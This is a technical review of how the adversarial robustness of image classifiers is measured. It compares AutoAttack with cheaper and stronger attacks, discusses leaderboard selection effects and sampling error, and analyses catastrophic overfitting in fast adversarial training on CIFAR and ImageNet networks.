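AutoAttack provides an independent check on DeepMind's multi-targeted results from 2019. The two sets of figures differ by at most 0.3 points on four networks. For the published adversarial network, published TRADES and the 40-layer local linearity network, they differ by at most 0.03 points, although the attacks use different losses and step-size rules.

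The multi-targeted attack on TRADES also used far more computation, with up to 180,000 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 1,000 for the two Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack combined. This makes it unlikely that the 2019 figures were far too high simply because the search was badly tuned. It doesn't prove that either figure is the worst case, because both attacks mainly follow gradients towards one class at a time and could miss the same images.

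### Testing the attacks themselves

AutoAttack does not measure how far its result is from the worst case. One way to look for a remaining gap is to run many other attacks and see whether any finds more mistakes.

*AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a very few outperformed all the others. Some implementations had faults that kept them from finding better solutions, and others did not run. Readers therefore cannot judge how strong an evaluation was from the attack's name alone. Such faults may be one reason why two papers reported FGSM-20 accuracies almost 2 points apart for the same published network.

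*AttackBench* scores an attack by comparing it with the best result from a whole pool of attacks. Each attack looks for the smallest harmful change to each image, and the smallest one that any attack in the pool finds becomes the reference. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues define the score as

$$\frac{A\,\varepsilon_{\min} - S_a}{A\,\varepsilon_{\min} - S^*}$$

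where $A$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and $S_a$ and $S^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve. Suppose $A$ is 80%, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 20 pixel units, and the areas are 8 and 7.6. The score is then $(16-8)/(16-7.6)$, or about 95%. An attack that matches the pool's best result on every image scores 100%.

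In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this from single attacks to combinations. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that improves the average score most per extra query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

### What more queries change

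Tripling the number of queries made very little difference under the maximum norm at the standard budgets. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks on 1,000 images each. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points (six images) and left it unchanged on half of the networks.

AutoAttack's figures are also within 0.9 points of the largest combination's on all 30 networks. On the 13 test networks, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average, although it used fewer queries. The two evaluations were designed separately, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that AutoAttack is close to the limit of what gradient-based attacks can find on such networks. They are not fully independent, since the combinations include a version of Auto-PGD.

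The number of queries AutoAttack makes varies by network. Under the maximum norm, it used 192 queries on a test network with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. It makes most of its queries on images that the network keeps classifying correctly, so the evaluation is slowest on the best defences, and researchers have developed faster substitutes.

AutoAttack's accuracy figures are less reliable when the budget limits straight-line (L2) distance. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query combination. The drops on the ten ImageNet networks range from 0.4 to 4.8 points. Here too, the ranking hardly changes, mainly because the networks' accuracies differ by much more than the drops. Only two neighbouring networks swap places, and they are one or two images apart in both evaluations.

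A weak evaluation can also be enough to reject a defence. More queries can only lower a network's measured accuracy, so Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries first. If its accuracy curve is already below that of an established defence tested with 12,000, they drop the new one. In their example, accuracy at 8/255 is 36.0% for the new defence after 4,000 queries and 66.7% for the established one after 12,000. The rule depends on the established figure being close to that defence's worst-case accuracy. If a stronger attack later lowered it to 30%, the rejection would have been a mistake.

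### When accuracy curves cross

The ranking of defences can also change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against both for the defences in their 2020 benchmark and found pairs whose curves cross, so that one defence is more accurate at a small budget or after few steps, and the other is more accurate at a larger budget or after more steps. They therefore recommended comparing whole curves.

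If two defences' accuracy curves cross as the number of attack steps grows, the ranking from the shorter attack was wrong. If they cross as the perturbation budget grows instead, both rankings can be correct, each at its own budget.

Using AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues also found that accuracy curves cross as the budget grows. Under a limit on straight-line distance, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Under the maximum norm, they found only one pair, on ImageNet, that swaps order beyond the standard budget. One network in that pair leads by almost 9 points at 4/255 (53.9% to 45.2%) but falls behind at a larger budget.

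They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve instead. This avoids having to choose a single budget, but a network can score well because of its accuracy at budgets nobody cares about. The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool, and all the attacks in their pool use gradients. They acknowledge that the score would not accurately measure defences with masked gradients.

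### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the maximum norm listed 99 networks. The leader, a 94-layer wide residual network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 59.53% for the best result in the 2020 survey. On ImageNet, the best figure is the 64% at 4/255 mentioned earlier.

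The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or another accepted evaluation. It differs from the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 99 networks. For 11 of these, the developers had added multi-targeted runs, which lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or at most 13 images out of 10,000. A further multi-targeted search therefore adds almost nothing to AutoAttack on these CIFAR-10 networks.

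The other five corrections are larger, at 0.37, 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points. Another column marks entries for which AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. Only the two largest of these five corrections seem to be marked, so an unmarked figure may still be wrong.

Three of the five highest AutoAttack figures on the leaderboard are too high by 2 to 7 points, while only one of the other 94 networks has a known error of more than 0.4 points. Ranking models by an imperfect attack is expected to produce this pattern, but people also examine the top entries more closely, and there may be errors further down that nobody has looked for.

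All three overstated leaders add a component to a network already on the leaderboard. Under AutoAttack, the additions appear to improve accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but by the best known figures, each modified network is 0.6 to 2.4 points less accurate than the original.

### Leaderboard entries have already passed the test

RobustBench's maintainers exclude networks with random components or an optimisation loop, because such features often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They argue in the documentation that these restrictions allow a standard attack to estimate robustness accurately. They also invite outside evaluations, in case developers adapt new defences to AutoAttack.

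The rules make the leaderboard more reliable, but they also make its networks unrepresentative of new defences. Since 2020, developers have been able to run AutoAttack before publishing, and they are unlikely to submit a defence that collapses under it. The networks near the top have therefore already been selected for withstanding AutoAttack. Researchers who measure how far the accuracy of these networks drops from a weak attack to AutoAttack will tend to find small drops of similar size, and a high rank correlation between the two accuracies.

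The 2020 survey suggests how strong this effect could be. Its networks came from papers written before AutoAttack existed, and the untargeted attack on cross-entropy had a rank correlation of 0.10 with AutoAttack. Removing the seven networks with the largest drops in accuracy raised the correlation to 0.97. A leaderboard doesn't filter networks this precisely. RobustBench still lists several of those seven near the bottom, but a study of only its top entries would leave them out.

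The survey was not a random sample either, because some researchers did not reply when Croce and Hein asked for their models, and others could not provide them. The missing defences might have been weaker than the ones in the survey, or they might have been poorly archived.

Most of the 30 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested also came from RobustBench, so the close agreement they found applies to defences that had already done well under AutoAttack. A new defence tested only with 20 steps of PGD has not been selected this way, and its accuracy could still fall by 2 points or by 40 under AutoAttack.

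## Cheaper evaluations tested against the full ensemble

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoAttack takes about 115 hours on one V100 graphics card for one of the two leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench and 177 hours for the other. That is too slow for developers who want to check robustness after every pass through the training data.

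### Where AutoAttack spends its computation

Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four parts separately on a 28-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average number of passes per test image, with their own attack in the last row.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
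| Auto-PGD, targeted | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| FAB | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square Attack | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.55% | 104 | 62 |

Run separately, the four attacks use more forward passes in total than the full ensemble, because AutoAttack runs each later attack only on images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. Square Attack uses by far the most forward passes, although it is the weakest of the four here. Targeted Auto-PGD alone gives an accuracy within 0.05 points of the full ensemble's, with an eighth of the forward passes and half of the backward passes. On a second network of the same size, the gap is 0.04 points.

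So on networks like these, an evaluator can save a lot of computation by leaving out Square Attack and FAB. But the ensemble includes those two for networks whose gradients mislead the other attacks, and this comparison doesn't test that case.

### Minimum-Margin: fewer target classes

Targeted Auto-PGD spends most of its steps on wrong classes that it has no chance of making the model predict. The attack in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) saves computation by targeting only the few wrong classes that the model scores highest on the original image. It tries them one at a time, in descending order of score, and stops at the first success. Gowal and colleagues had already found that two targets could be enough to beat untargeted search.

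The amount of computation this attack needs doesn't grow with the number of classes. Gao and colleagues report that choosing and ordering the targets cut computation time by 76% on CIFAR-10 and by 98.5% on CIFAR-100. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the attack took 3% of AutoAttack's time, and they describe its success rate as comparable.

The attack maximises the plain single-target loss $z_t - z_y$, without AutoAttack's rescaling. Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of scaling the scores on CIFAR-10, and the unscaled version made the network misclassify the most images. Rescaling matters less here than for cross-entropy, because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of this loss's gradient, and the attack uses only the sign.

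### Constraint relaxation: searching outside the box

Constraint relaxation also attacks a few high-scoring classes one at a time, but it temporarily lets the search leave the permitted set. This is meant to help a run stuck at a local peak inside the set get around it by passing just outside.

The search for each target class lasts up to 150 steps, in five blocks of 30. The step size $\alpha$ halves at the start of each block. With a budget of 8 pixel units, the first block goes as follows:

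1. For 10 steps of size 4, the search may change each pixel value by up to 12 units.
2. For the next 10 steps, the usual limit of 8 applies.
3. For one step, the limit shrinks to 4, which pulls the image back towards the original and acts as a partial restart.
4. For the last 9 steps, the limit is 8 again.

After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true budget and checks whether the network misclassifies that copy. The wider limit therefore affects only the search, and every success the attack reports is within the budget. The attack has five restarts, but from the second one on, it continues only with images that the network came close to misclassifying in the previous run.

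Pan and colleagues tested this attack on 105 RobustBench networks: 60 for CIFAR-10, 30 for CIFAR-100 and 15 for ImageNet. It succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes.

The differences in accuracy are small. Pan and colleagues list both figures for 50 of the networks, and the median gap, calculated from their list, is 0.09 points, with constraint relaxation giving the lower accuracy. Constraint relaxation was weaker than AutoAttack on three of the 50, by at most 0.06 points. On three others the gap in its favour was much larger than usual, with accuracy 0.35, 0.52 and 0.71 points lower than under AutoAttack.

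Relaxing the limit explains the attack's extra successes. When Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation and kept everything else, accuracy on six leading networks rose by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points, which was still within 0.1 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. The reduction in computation must therefore come mostly from the other choices, such as trying few targets, dropping images early when the attack is unlikely to succeed on them, and leaving out Square Attack.

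The reported pass counts are lower than the printed algorithm would produce. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, 73.59% of images survive the attack. If each of them used all 150 steps for even one target, the average over the test set would be at least 110 backward passes, but the paper reports 65. The code probably stops attacking many images sooner than the paper describes, so anyone who reimplements the attack from that description may see a smaller saving.

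Pan and colleagues also checked whether AutoAttack's misses were due to chance. On the 28-layer network in the table above, constraint relaxation succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus 18 more. They reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds. It failed every time on 10 of them, and its average success rate over all 18 was about 13%. One more run would therefore succeed on two or three of the 18, lowering the measured accuracy by only about 0.02 points.

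### Hybrid attacks: changing the loss partway

An attack can also save computation by running a single untargeted search and changing the loss during it. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* split 100 steps of PGD into equal stages with different losses. On all 25 networks tested, starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss gave lower accuracy than either loss alone. Reversing the order made the attack weaker on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks.

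A single run of 100 gradient steps, using three losses in turn, left 53.41% accuracy on the published TRADES model and 59.97% on the 28-layer network trained with unlabelled images. In the 2020 survey, AutoAttack left 53.08% and 59.53%, which are lower by about 0.3 and 0.4 points.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) applies the same idea to Auto-PGD. Its simplest version uses cross-entropy only for the gradient that Auto-PGD computes before its main loop, then switches to the DLR loss. Auto-PGD's first step is large enough to cross the whole box, so that gradient may determine which region the run searches, which could explain why a single gradient makes a difference. The improved version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. It switches to the ordinary DLR loss once the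 tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images.

The hybrid was compared with targeted Auto-PGD on 12 networks, but not with the full AutoAttack. The improved hybrid left accuracy 0.01 to 0.70 percentage points higher than the targeted attack did. It was 5 to 8 times faster on the eight networks where it used one restart, but less than twice as fast on the other four, where it used five.

Six of the 12 networks also appear in Pan and colleagues' results, which allows a comparison with AutoAttack. All six are wide residual networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used five restarts on the last two networks in the table and one on the others.

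| Network | Untargeted, DLR | Improved hybrid | Targeted, DLR | AutoAttack | Constraint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 67.31% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 71.61% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 70.69% | 70.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 38.83% | 38.67% |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 43.92% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 42.67% | 42.57% |
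| CIFAR-10, WRN-A4 design | 66.85% | 65.89% | 65.82% | 65.79% | 65.71% |
| CIFAR-100, another 28-layer network | 33.42% | 32.24% | 32.09% | 32.06% | 31.95% |

Accuracy measured with the hybrid is 0.05 to 0.21 points above AutoAttack's figure on these networks, while the ordinary untargeted attack, which takes the same time as the hybrid, gives accuracy 0.8 to 1.4 points above AutoAttack's. A gap of 0.2 points would rarely matter when choosing between defences. The hybrid did worst on a network for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, missing the targeted result by 0.70 points.

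### Sampling error

Researchers can also save computation by testing fewer images. A July 2026 paper on privacy, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, and several of the ImageNet comparisons described earlier used 1,000. If a network's accuracy under an attack is $p$ and the test uses $n$ randomly chosen images, the measured figure will fall within this distance of $p$ about 95% of the time:

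$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50% accuracy, the error is about ±3.1 points with 1,000 images, ±2.0 with 2,500 and ±1.0 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

This makes a faster attack more attractive than a smaller sample. On the network in the first table, constraint relaxation needs about 40 times fewer forward and backward passes in total than AutoAttack. An evaluator could therefore run it on all 10,000 images with the computation AutoAttack needs for 250. The sampling error would be about ±1 point instead of ±6, and the attack would be almost as strong.

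### Comparing two models on the same images

The error of a difference between two models is smaller when both face the same images. Some images are easy for every model and some are hard for every model, so an unusually easy sample raises both accuracies together, and most of that luck cancels in the difference. Only the images on which the models disagree affect it. If $b$ images survive only on the first model and $c$ only on the second, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with an error of about

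$$\pm\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose two models score 52% and 50% on the same 1,000 images, and they disagree on 100 of them, with the first model right on 60 and the second on 40. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of ±2. If each model had been tested on a different set of 1,000 images, the margin would have been ±4.4 points. Researchers need the result for each image to calculate the smaller margin, and most papers publish only the totals.

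A small lead can be due to chance even when both networks are tested on the same images. Qin and colleagues found adversarial training 0.8 points ahead of feature denoising on 1,000 ImageNet images, a difference of eight images. By the formula above, that lead exceeds the sampling error only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than 17 images.

The same calculation works for two attacks on one model. On the 28-layer CIFAR-10 network in the second table, constraint relaxation succeeded on 15 images where AutoAttack failed, and AutoAttack succeeded on 5 where constraint relaxation failed. The difference in success rate is 0.10 ± 0.09 percentage points. With two separate samples of 10,000 images, the error would have been ±1.3 points, too large to detect this difference.

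### More images do not fix a weak attack

Testing on more images reduces the sampling error, but not the overestimate of accuracy from a weak attack. Suppose a network's worst-case accuracy is 50% and a weak attack misses mistakes on 2% of all images. A test on 1,000 images will give about 52%, plus or minus 3 points, a range that includes the true figure. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to about 1 point and the range no longer includes the true figure.

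Testing both models on the same images doesn't remove this error from a comparison either, unless the attack misses the same number of mistakes on each model. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons, those numbers often differed.

### A shortened AutoAttack

Both kinds of error affect an evaluation in a June 2026 paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. The evaluation shortens AutoAttack to 40 steps, leaves out FAB, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. The paper says the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, but argues that this doesn't affect its comparisons because every model is tested with the same settings.

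The 0.5 points can only apply to the existing networks the paper uses as baselines, because its own modified versions have no leaderboard entry. Pan and colleagues list an AutoAttack result on the full test set for five of those baselines.

| Baseline | Shortened AutoAttack | Full AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94 layers | 74.1% | 73.71% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | 71.3% | 70.69% | +0.6 |
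| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 67.7% | 67.73% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | 42.7% | 42.67% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 38.6% | 39.18% | −0.6 |

On the last of these networks, the shortened version gave a lower accuracy than the full ensemble. Fewer steps and fewer attacks can't make an evaluation stronger on the same images, so the difference probably comes from which images were sampled. For a random quarter of the test set, the sampling error relative to the full set is about ±1.6 points at these accuracies. The five differences average 0.1 points, but are too noisy to show whether the shortened attack overstates accuracy by 0, 0.5 or 1 point.

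The modified networks are also harder to attack than the baselines. They classify an image by comparing its features with a typical example of each class, computed partly from their predictions for the other images in the batch. A small change to an image can switch one of those predictions abruptly, and the paper acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradients. Its evaluation therefore uses attacks on two smoother substitutes for each modified network, followed by Square Attack on the network itself.

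An error of 0.5 points on the baselines is weak evidence of how large the error is on the modified networks. The paper reports gains of 1.6 to 2.3 points over the three CIFAR-10 baselines in the table. If the attacks overestimate accuracy by 2 points more on the modified networks than on the originals, most of that gain disappears.

### The networks behind the savings

Nearly all the networks in these tests were adversarially trained, and their developers did not set out to mask gradients. Most also came from RobustBench, so they had already done well under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao (2026) avoided that selection in *FastAT Benchmark* by training their own networks, three with each of about twenty fast versions of adversarial training. They ran both AutoAttack and constraint relaxation on these networks.

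For nearly every method, average accuracy under constraint relaxation is within 0.2 points of that under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The largest exception is ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy is 39.77% under constraint relaxation and 32.46% under AutoAttack, and its three runs differ greatly.

The averages and standard deviations suggest that one of the three runs collapsed. If the other two were about equally robust, their accuracy is near 47% under both AutoAttack and constraint relaxation, while the third run's is about 3% under AutoAttack, 25% under constraint relaxation and 37% under 50-step PGD. Constraint relaxation would then be accurate for the two sound networks but overestimate the collapsed one's robustness by more than 20 points, even though nobody had designed that network to mask its gradients. On CIFAR-100,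 the accuracy of NU-AT, another unstable method, averages 17.66% under constraint relaxation and 14.41% under AutoAttack.

Running Square Attack on a sample of the images that survive the low-compute attack would be a partial safeguard. For 100 images, this takes at most 500,000 forward passes, compared with about 1.7 million for constraint relaxation on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. If Square Attack could break 5% of the surviving images, the chance that it breaks none of the 100 sampled would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Even if it broke none, the network might not be robust, because Square Attack also fails badly on some networks.

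## Training experiments: models fitted to a weak attack

Researchers can also keep the evaluation fixed and change the attack used in training. Adversarial training raises accuracy under the attack it trains on, whether the network becomes robust or only learns to defeat that attack.

### Training with one to sixteen steps

Qin and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and varied the number of PGD steps in the training attack. They tracked the local linearity measure γ during training and ran the multi-targeted attack on the finished networks.

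| Training steps | γ, order of magnitude | No attack | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Accuracy under the multi-targeted attack rises from zero to 46% between two and four steps. Going from four steps to sixteen adds only 0.23 points, about as much as repeated training runs can differ.

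Qin and colleagues list no weak-attack accuracy for these five networks, so the drop is unknown. But they also trained slightly narrower networks with one and two steps, and the long untargeted attack reduced both to 0.00% as well. These networks withstand attacks that optimise too little, but a longer search breaks them even without separate targets.

Two steps are sometimes enough. Other two-step training at the same perturbation budget has produced wide 28-layer networks with about 51% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Step size may explain the difference. Qin and colleagues usually trained with a step size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the allowed range for each value is only 0.063 wide, so a single step can move a value from one end to the other.

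### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

The training attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single signed-gradient step as large as the budget. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) called the way this training can fail "catastrophic overfitting". *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack together with a sudden fall under another attack. Both changes occur on training and test images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. Catastrophic overfitting also happens when a one-step version of DeepFool replaces FGSM.

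*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* follows the collapse in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. From one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) falls from 45% to 0.5%. More frequent measurements break the event into stages:

1. At first, the FGSM step points in nearly the same direction as a longer PGD search. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.
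2. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine falls to about 0.3. PGD-10 accuracy has not yet collapsed.
3. Within 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy falls from 44% to 11%, and the cosine reaches zero. Accuracy on unaltered images rises from 73% to 80%.
4. The FGSM step now has almost no effect, so the network is in practice training on ordinary images. Its accuracy under FGSM keeps rising.

Accuracy under three-step PGD is also misleading, because it rises to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapses. Each of the three steps is 2/255, so the attack can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, although the allowed range is 16/255 wide.

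Images become vulnerable at different times during the collapse. About 16% of the images that were robust at the start become vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with a small logit margin tend to become vulnerable first, and a second training run gave a similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

Training doesn't repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. The paper compares the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stays within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network loses about three quarters of its PGD-10 accuracy.

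### Larger budgets make collapse more likely

The next table gives the accuracy of 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over three runs. The budget is the same in training and testing.

| Training attack | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 66.1% | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
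| Free adversarial training | 62.5% | 53.2% | 46.0% | 39.9% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Two-step PGD | 67.6% | 57.4% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.3% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

Plain FGSM training comes within 3 points of ten-step training at 6/255 but fails completely at 8/255. Training with stronger attacks also fails, but at larger budgets, which fits the theory because γ cannot decrease as the box grows. The averages also combine runs that succeeded with runs that failed completely. For free adversarial training at 12/255, the spread between runs is consistent with two runs near 34% and one at zero.

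The threshold varies with the network and dataset. A VGG-16 network survived FGSM training at 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the 18-layer network already fell to about 14% at 4/255.

The timing of the collapse is also hard to predict. Plain FGSM training at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 13 in one experiment and between epochs 19 and 21 in another. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports a collapse around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and around epoch 180 with Wong and colleagues' faster variant. A short training run can therefore look safe because it ended before the collapse.

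### Adding noise before the step

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training with a budget of 8/255 could work if each step began from a random point within that budget. They measured accuracy with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The third column, calculated from their settings, gives the share of pixel values that the training attack moves to the edge of the budget.

| Starting point | Step size | Values at the edge | Accuracy under PGD |
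|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 100% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 50% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 0.00% |

Both failures come from attacks that only produce changes at the corners of the box. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to this restricted set. Stopping training before the collapse prevented both failures, giving robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%, but seven-step PGD training reached 50.69%.

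A later method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. In experiments with the step size fixed at 10/255, noise of up to 4/255 moves every pixel value by 6/255 to 14/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and accuracy under PGD is zero. Noise of up to 8/255 moves the values by 2/255 to 18/255, and accuracy is 49.7%. Because the larger noise also allows larger changes, making the training changes smaller can't be the only way noise helps, and covering a wider range of changes seems to matter more.

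### Keeping the gradient reliable

GradAlign, another remedy, penalises differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point, so that the gradient used for a single step stays roughly accurate across the rest of the box. GradAlign and N-FGSM both avoid collapse up to 16/255 on the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network. Under AutoAttack, each keeps about 44% accuracy at 8/255 and 18% to 19% at 16/255, so their robustness is not limited to PGD. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,941 for N-FGSM.

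Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty works similarly. With two search steps, adversarial training gave 0.00% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, while training with the penalty gave 44.50%. With one step, the penalty gave only 1.60%, probably because such a short search seldom finds where the loss surface curves most.

These results suggest that single-step training fails when the gradient at one point stops describing the loss nearby. They don't settle what starts the process, and several explanations compete:

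- Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, blame pixel values with very small gradients. FGSM moves these as far as all the others, so their remedy sets the small gradients to zero before the step.
- Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to training images on which the attack step works against its own objective. Training on them distorts the decision boundary and produces more of them. Lin also finds that networks come to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", and disrupts these by perturbing the weights.
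- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular prediction. They treat it by fine-tuning the network or suppressing outlying weights.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tests a remedy that changes neither the attack nor the loss. Whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, training resets the weights to their running average and continues. Without these resets, the underlying method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, collapsed in two of four runs. With them, none of four runs collapsed, and average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. According to the paper, zero collapses in four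 runs is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

In one run, resetting at a fixed epoch worked almost as well as resetting on detection, so the averaged weights matter more than the method of detection. But resets helped much less in plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights also drift and accuracy reached only 38.34%. Resets therefore need a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust.

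### Choosing a model by the same kind of attack

A developer can't use FGSM accuracy to check whether a network trained with a single-step attack has collapsed. FGSM accuracy is higher after a collapse than before, so picking the network with the higher score would favour the collapsed one. The size of the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable warning either, since healthy runs can have gaps of 15 points.

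Selecting weights by their accuracy under a longer attack can cause the same problem. Pan and Yao keep the weights with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. This usually helps, and together with weight averaging it explains why plain FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in their benchmark instead of zero. But it also makes them more likely to keep weights on which PGD-10 happens to fail. One collapsed run in the weight-drift experiments still had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images, while its test accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

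### Multi-step training

If training against an attack always made that attack uninformative about stronger ones, networks trained with multi-step PGD should have much higher accuracy under PGD than under stronger attacks. To test this, the table shows CIFAR-10 results for six of Pan and Yao's 21 methods, averaged over three runs. LIET and SSAT are single-step methods designed to prevent collapse.

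| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 4.0 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 4.6 |
| FGSM | 42.99% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.7 |
| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.9 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.7 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 14.1 |

The two multi-step networks have the smallest drops from PGD-10 to AutoAttack of all 21 methods, although PGD-10 resembles their training attack most closely. PGD-10 also ranks them in the same order as AutoAttack, with a gap of 6.7 points between them compared with 6.2 under AutoAttack. So PGD-10 still gives a useful score for networks trained on a strong enough attack, even though the score is about 4 points too high. On CIFAR-100 the multi-step drops are 5.2 and 5.4 points, and a few single-step methods have smaller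 ones.

Multi-step training may also fit a network to the attack used in training, though less than single-step training does. Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack steps when they retrained networks adversarially, and these networks had the largest drops in accuracy in their CIFAR-10 comparison.

Across all 21 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy under PGD-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.90, but the method that ranks first under AutoAttack, multi-step training with averaged weights, ranks seventh under PGD-10. LIET is 1.6 points more accurate than this method under PGD-10 but 0.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

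SSAT is the hardest case to detect. Its accuracy falls by less than a point between 10 and 50 steps of PGD, so the search appears to have converged. Yet AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 13 points. More PGD steps would probably not have revealed this drop, although they do reveal an ordinary collapse. Checking SSAT requires an attack with a different loss or separate target classes.

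## Case reports: defences whose measured robustness collapsed

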